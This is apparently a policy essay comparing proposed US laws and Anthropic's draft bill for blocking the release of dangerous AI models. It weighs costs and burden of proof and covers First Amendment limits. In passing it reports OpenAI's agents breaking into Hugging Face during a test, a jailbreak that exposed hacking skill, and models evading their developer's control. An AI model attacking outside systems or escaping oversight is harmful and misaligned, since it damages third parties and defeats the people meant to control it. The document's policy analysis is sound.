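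The cost of the shutdown is difficult to measure, but the invented figures used earlier for a three-month delay give some idea. If a model is worth $2 billion a month to society, 19 days without it cost about $1.3 billion. To justify that, the shutdown would have had to make a $500 billion catastrophe about 0.25 percentage points less likely. Most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, so the real loss was probably much smaller. If they lost only a fifth of the value, a reduction of 0.05 points would be enough. A reduction of that size is believable if the jailbreak gave anyone the full hacking skill of Mythos 5. If other models could already do everything the jailbreak allowed, as Anthropic found, the shutdown reduced the risk by almost nothing, and the public mainly got Anthropic's promises about future models in return for the loss.

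Defenders lost more than the average user, because the approved users of Mythos 5 were looking for flaws in important software and had to stop for at least two weeks. Many waited longer because the June 26 exemption covered only some American organizations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

Foreign customers also learned that the US government can cut them off without notice. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Unhappy customers can turn to other suppliers, as buyers of American nuclear exports could after 1978. European companies, for example, can already download Chinese models that nobody can switch off.

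## Bills to let the US government block a release

In June 2026 the administration had no law written for stopping the release of a dangerous model. Members of Congress have since proposed several, and Anthropic has drafted its own, but none has passed. The proposals differ most in who can block a release: a judge, a cabinet secretary, or a regulator whose approval the developer needs.

### The proposals in Congress

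The idea predates Mythos Preview. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, officials would first use the test results to recommend standards and licensing requirements, so any licensing would come later.

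On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. They took it from a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that under that draft, the government's testing center, CAISI, would license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers, and developers would pay $1 million for each violation of the rules. NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

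OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face made lawmakers more willing to go beyond audits. A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals made by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer releases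 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

Senate negotiators have worked on a fourth bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their September draft combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so it would raise much the same questions about what counts as "reasonable" as SB 1047 did. This is probably the bill that Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, attribute to Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. In October the negotiators seemed far from a deal.

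Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any not passed by early January will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress. Meanwhile, the White House has acted on safety audits without legislation. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

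Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework, published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later.

Covered developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and a risk report every six months. Within six months after the law passes, they would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

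The agency could act on four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

An agency could establish the first three without deciding how dangerous the model is, which avoids much of the difficulty with capability tests. METR's ten business days with Mythos 5.1 might not satisfy the third. The fourth depends on a judgment about danger, but under one of Anthropic's options the agency could rely only on the developer's or the evaluator's findings, not its own view of the risk.

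The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. These remedies would often come late. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed," so a developer with no earlier violations might release a dangerous model before the agency had grounds to act.

Anthropic suggests several ways to keep the agency from abusing its power, without insisting on any one. The law could require the agency to sue for every remedy. In an emergency, the agency could issue a provisional order that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could ask for fast judicial review.

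In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico obtained it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when they foresaw an imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

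Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but the bill is weaker than the framework in several places. The framework defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material," as state law does, whereas the draft requires the risk to be imminent. The draft also uses the threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion to determine which models the government may stop, whereas California uses it to determine which risks a developer has to write about.

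Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under the draft bill, Commerce would petition a federal court to block a release and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

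A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, because the government's whole case would be about it. Removing the evaluator's finding as a ground for action is more serious. Under the June version, an independent report of significant risk would have been enough to take a developer to court, whereas the October version would require Commerce to prove the danger itself, with whatever staff it had.

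### How the designs compare

| Proposal | What allows a block | Who evaluates | Who decides | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June) | One of four violations | Developer and independent evaluator | Agency or court, depending on the option | Kept unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Independent evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court | Overridden |
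| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government judgment that a model is dangerous | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department | Stronger laws kept |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws kept |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Independent verification organizations | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Stronger laws kept |

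The burden of proof moves from the government to the developer down the table. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the government loses under Anthropic's draft bill and the developer loses under the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is in between, because a developer has to meet the federal standards but the secretary has to find a reason for an emergency order.

Which developers the law should cover is less settled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, and applied its main duties only to those above $500 million. A revenue test exempts university laboratories and new companies, even if they publish the weights of a dangerous model.

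How long an order lasts matters almost as much as who issues it. Anthropic's June framework sets the clearest limits. A ban ends when the developer corrects the violation, and a provisional order ends unless a judge confirms it. Under an order with no end date, a developer would have to guess what would satisfy the government, as Anthropic did with the Commerce Department in June. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), but that would help a developer only if the appeal were fast.

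Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* from November, borrows hazard categories from nuclear regulation. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could seriously harm people off the site, across the site or only close to the material. Similar categories would let an AI regulator increase a developer's duties step by step rather than choose between a ban and no restrictions. But the department categorizes most facilities by the quantity of radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure, while an AI regulator would have to rely on capability tests.

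### One model under three designs

Suppose one of these proposals has become law and a developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Independent or government evaluators, depending on the law, have just finished testing it. They estimate a 5% chance that within a year the model, with its safeguards on, will enable a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluators first have to decide whether a 5% chance of an attack within a year is an imminent risk. That is about a 0.4% chance in the first month, which a judge might call foreseeable but not imminent. The government could answer that the risk begins on the day of release, even if the attack comes much later. If the evaluators accept that argument and use their full 72 hours, Commerce has eleven days to prepare its own case and persuade a judge.

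The judge then has to consider the cost of the order. If the model is worth $2 billion a month to society, the invented figure used earlier, and attacks of this size cost $30 billion on average, blocking the model for a month would cost society $2 billion and avoid about $130 million in expected damage. The judge would probably refuse the order, and the developer would release the model on schedule.

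Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be working inside the company and could report the finding the same day. The Commerce Secretary alone could then block the release as unacceptably dangerous, possibly within hours. Whether 5% is unacceptable would depend on the federal standards. Until those take effect, the secretary would have only the emergency power, which Jacobs describes as covering "a serious and immediate danger." That test is about as hard to apply to a 5% risk as Anthropic's, but the developer would have to go to court to challenge the secretary's decision.

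The MONITOR Act would block the model without the regulator having to issue an order. The developer would submit the evaluation and wait for approval. The model would stay unreleased if the regulator refused, asked for stronger safeguards or did not reply. If a second evaluator put the risk at 1%, the developer would have to persuade the regulator to accept the lower figure.

The draft bill would probably allow this release, the SAFE AI Act would leave the decision to the secretary, and the MONITOR Act would block the release by default. On these figures, releasing the whole model is better than blocking it, but withholding only the hacking function from the general public for a month would be better still. If that function accounts for 5% of the model's value, withholding it would cost $100 million and could prevent $130 million in damage. A legal power to restrict one function would do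 more good here than moving the decision from a judge to a secretary.

The draft bill's trigger is defensible for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the government can return to court with better evidence. It is a poor trigger for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. After publication, the risk no longer depends on what the developer does, so a judge who waited until an attack was imminent would miss the only time an order could work, which is before the weights are released.

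### Models used only inside the company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a law that covered only releases would not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act covers this case most directly because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the developer's research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

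The power to limit a company's internal use of a model is much larger than the power to bar its release. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a limit was sensible, because there would be no customers to complain and no rival's equal product to compare. But a developer that automates its research could go from a harmless model to a dangerous one before a law covering only releases gave anyone reason to look.

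Approval under the MONITOR Act applies to release. Schiff has also argued for oversight before that point, and in September called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Someone would still need the authority to act on the dangers those monitors report.

Anthropic's framework would make developers report on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell. The October draft covers a model's use as well as its release, and Hashim credits it with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated research than FRONTIER, the bill its critics prefer. The original FRONTIER text came from a draft with one advantage of its own, which was that an event could count as a critical safety incident without actual injury or loss. A break-in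 like the one at Hugging Face could therefore have counted, though it apparently does not under California's law on loss of control.

### Large developers and the rules they write

When a company writes its own bill, critics suspect an early form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Their best evidence is how Anthropic's October draft treats evaluators. In June the company warned against "evaluator shopping," in which developers pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that developers pay into a common fund. In October it instead proposed that evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the developers they examine, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

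Even with that condition, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The Commerce Department could not correct this, because the draft would not let it set standards for evaluators or for model safety.

Anthropic can fairly reply that its proposals would burden large developers but not small ones, whereas regulatory capture usually does the opposite. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by saying that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The company's experience in June gives it a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, though Mowshowitz concludes that it worries more about enforcement against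 itself than about weak enforcement against everyone.

A legislature can use a company's technical knowledge without accepting its view of who should assess it. OpenAI published its own blueprint in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, who would have to build a new industry. The institute suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act follows that approach. However, its evaluators would work every day among the people they assess and might hope to work for them later, so they would need something like the cooling-off periods that Anthropic proposed for private evaluators.

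### Favoritism and delay

Every bill in the table from FRONTIER down would give the power to block a release to the department that sent Anthropic its letter on June 12. A secretary whom the president can fire could delay a critic's model and approve a donor's. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would at least have to issue an order, which the developer could challenge. Under the MONITOR Act, an official could do the same damage by not answering an application, and a bad motive is harder to prove for a delay than for a decision.

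FRONTIER's lack of binding safety standards is a weakness even for developers who might welcome it, because standards also restrain officials. If the law doesn't say how safe a model has to be, a developer whose release is blocked can argue little in court except that the government treated a competitor better. To prove that, it would need the competitor's test results, which the government may keep secret.

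Anthropic's draft protects developers best, since no official could stop a model alone. But someone has to be able to act if a safeguard fails outside business hours, and the provisional order in the June framework is better suited to that. If the order expired after 14 days without a judge's approval, a mistaken or malicious one against a model worth $2 billion a month to society would cost roughly $900 million at most, and less if users could switch to another model. Congress would also have to forbid officials from reissuing the same order.

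Delays depend partly on how many staff the regulator has. The institute commented that the gate in OpenAI's blueprint would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Even a regulator with enough capacity for a year's applications can fall behind, because competitors tend to release models close together. A regulator that reviews one model at a time, taking three weeks for each, can handle 17 a year. If five developers applied in the same week, the last would wait 15 weeks for a decision, and each would have a reason to apply early with an unfinished model.

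The choice between the MONITOR Act and the other bills therefore depends heavily on funding. Regulators need a generous budget to approve releases without long delays and to make the power to block them more than a formality.

The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary the emergency power almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. At the pace Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, AI's cyber skills would grow about fourteenfold before the standards took effect. The regulator needs time to hire people and write tests, but Anthropic's six-month deadline for the first independent evaluations looks more realistic, provided there are enough evaluators to hire.

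### What happens to state law

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted on ArcaMax, objected that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

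Five months later, none of the three bills that would let the federal government block a release overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. California's lawsuit and Governor Newsom's new plan probably make preemption harder to accept, because states now have more to lose.

In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only after enacting a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only on the matters that regime covers. Its October draft would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave child safety laws and some others in place. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Newsom's proposed emergency shutdown would be void. Calvin thinks the draft would make it harder than it is today for a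 court to restrict a frontier model.

There is a good argument for giving one national authority control over releases. Suppose that five states could each block releases, and each wrongly blocked one harmless model in ten. If their mistakes were independent, 41% of harmless models would be blocked in at least one state. In practice the figure would be lower, because states would read the same test reports and make many of the same mistakes. Still, one large state's order could delay a national release if the company found it impractical to exclude that state's residents.

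This argument justifies preempting state power to stop a model, but not state disclosure rules, whistleblower protection or liability, which don't delay releases. It also doesn't justify preemption if the federal authority can act only in near-certain emergencies, because then nobody could act in the remaining cases. In Hashim's article, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, makes the related point that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can change over time.

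### Clear authority from Congress

Congress can regulate the sale of AI models under its power over interstate and foreign commerce. The president's power to stop a release without Congress is much more doubtful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during a war without a law that allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

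A power to keep the country's most valuable software off the market is probably significant enough to need clear authorization from Congress. A statute should therefore state whether "release" includes publishing weights and whether it includes remote use through the company's servers, which was the weakest part of the government's case in June. Congress must also give the agency some principle to follow. Courts have accepted standards as loose as "the public interest," but a looser standard gives a developer more room to argue that an official acted arbitrarily.

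### Weights as speech

The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a document, and courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court decided that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but allowed a ban on posting it. The court reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did, as long as the government's aim was unrelated to the ideas the code expressed.

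Weights fit the second case better than the first. Nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and most people download them to run the model. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a developer might argue that training a model involves choices about what it should tell people. The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

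If a court applied the *Corley* approach, the government would have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic or a mass cyberattack is clearly an important interest. A narrow order, such as one that lets vetted researchers have the weights, would more easily meet the second requirement. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used a similar test to uphold a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and gave considerable weight to Congress's judgment about national security.

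The government would face a stricter test if a court regarded the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court treated such bans as almost always unconstitutional, though it suggested that the government could block publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime. In 1971 the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

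A 5% chance of a billion-dollar attack would clearly fail that test. Anthropic's word "imminent" may set too high a bar as policy, but it is close to what a court would require if it considered model weights fully protected speech.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent is a 1979 case about nuclear weapons. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person worked it out.

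In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but he thought that wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to nuclear war. He also said the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, partly because Congress had passed a law that specifically allowed an injunction in such cases. That reasoning helps supporters of a federal AI statute, because an order under a law that named biological weapons and cyberattacks would be easier to defend in court than one based on a general power over exports.

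The rest of the story helps them less. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing similar information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article that fall. No appeals court ruled, so the decision doesn't bind other courts. The injunction lasted about six months, about as long as open-weight models now take to catch up with closed ones in cyber skills.

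### Approval as a prior restraint

A requirement to get permission first raises the constitutional question most directly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must promptly go to court and prove the case there, and that any ban before the court's decision must be brief. The Court later accepted looser procedures for permits that don't depend on what people say, such as permits for large events in a park, if the rules are clear and a court can review the decision.

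If judges applied the film rule to weights, the MONITOR Act would be the hardest to defend, since it puts the burden on the developer and bars release until the regulator agrees. Anthropic's draft would be the easiest to defend because the government has to convince a court before it can block a release. The SAFE AI Act might survive if the secretary's orders expired within days unless a judge confirmed them. Under the park rule, even requiring government approval could be lawful if the statute set clear standards and a deadline.

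An approval requirement carries less constitutional risk for models that stay on the company's servers, because selling access to a working system looks more like a service than a publication. Developers have their best claim to be speaking when they release open weights, so the requirement is most open to challenge where it has the strongest practical justification.
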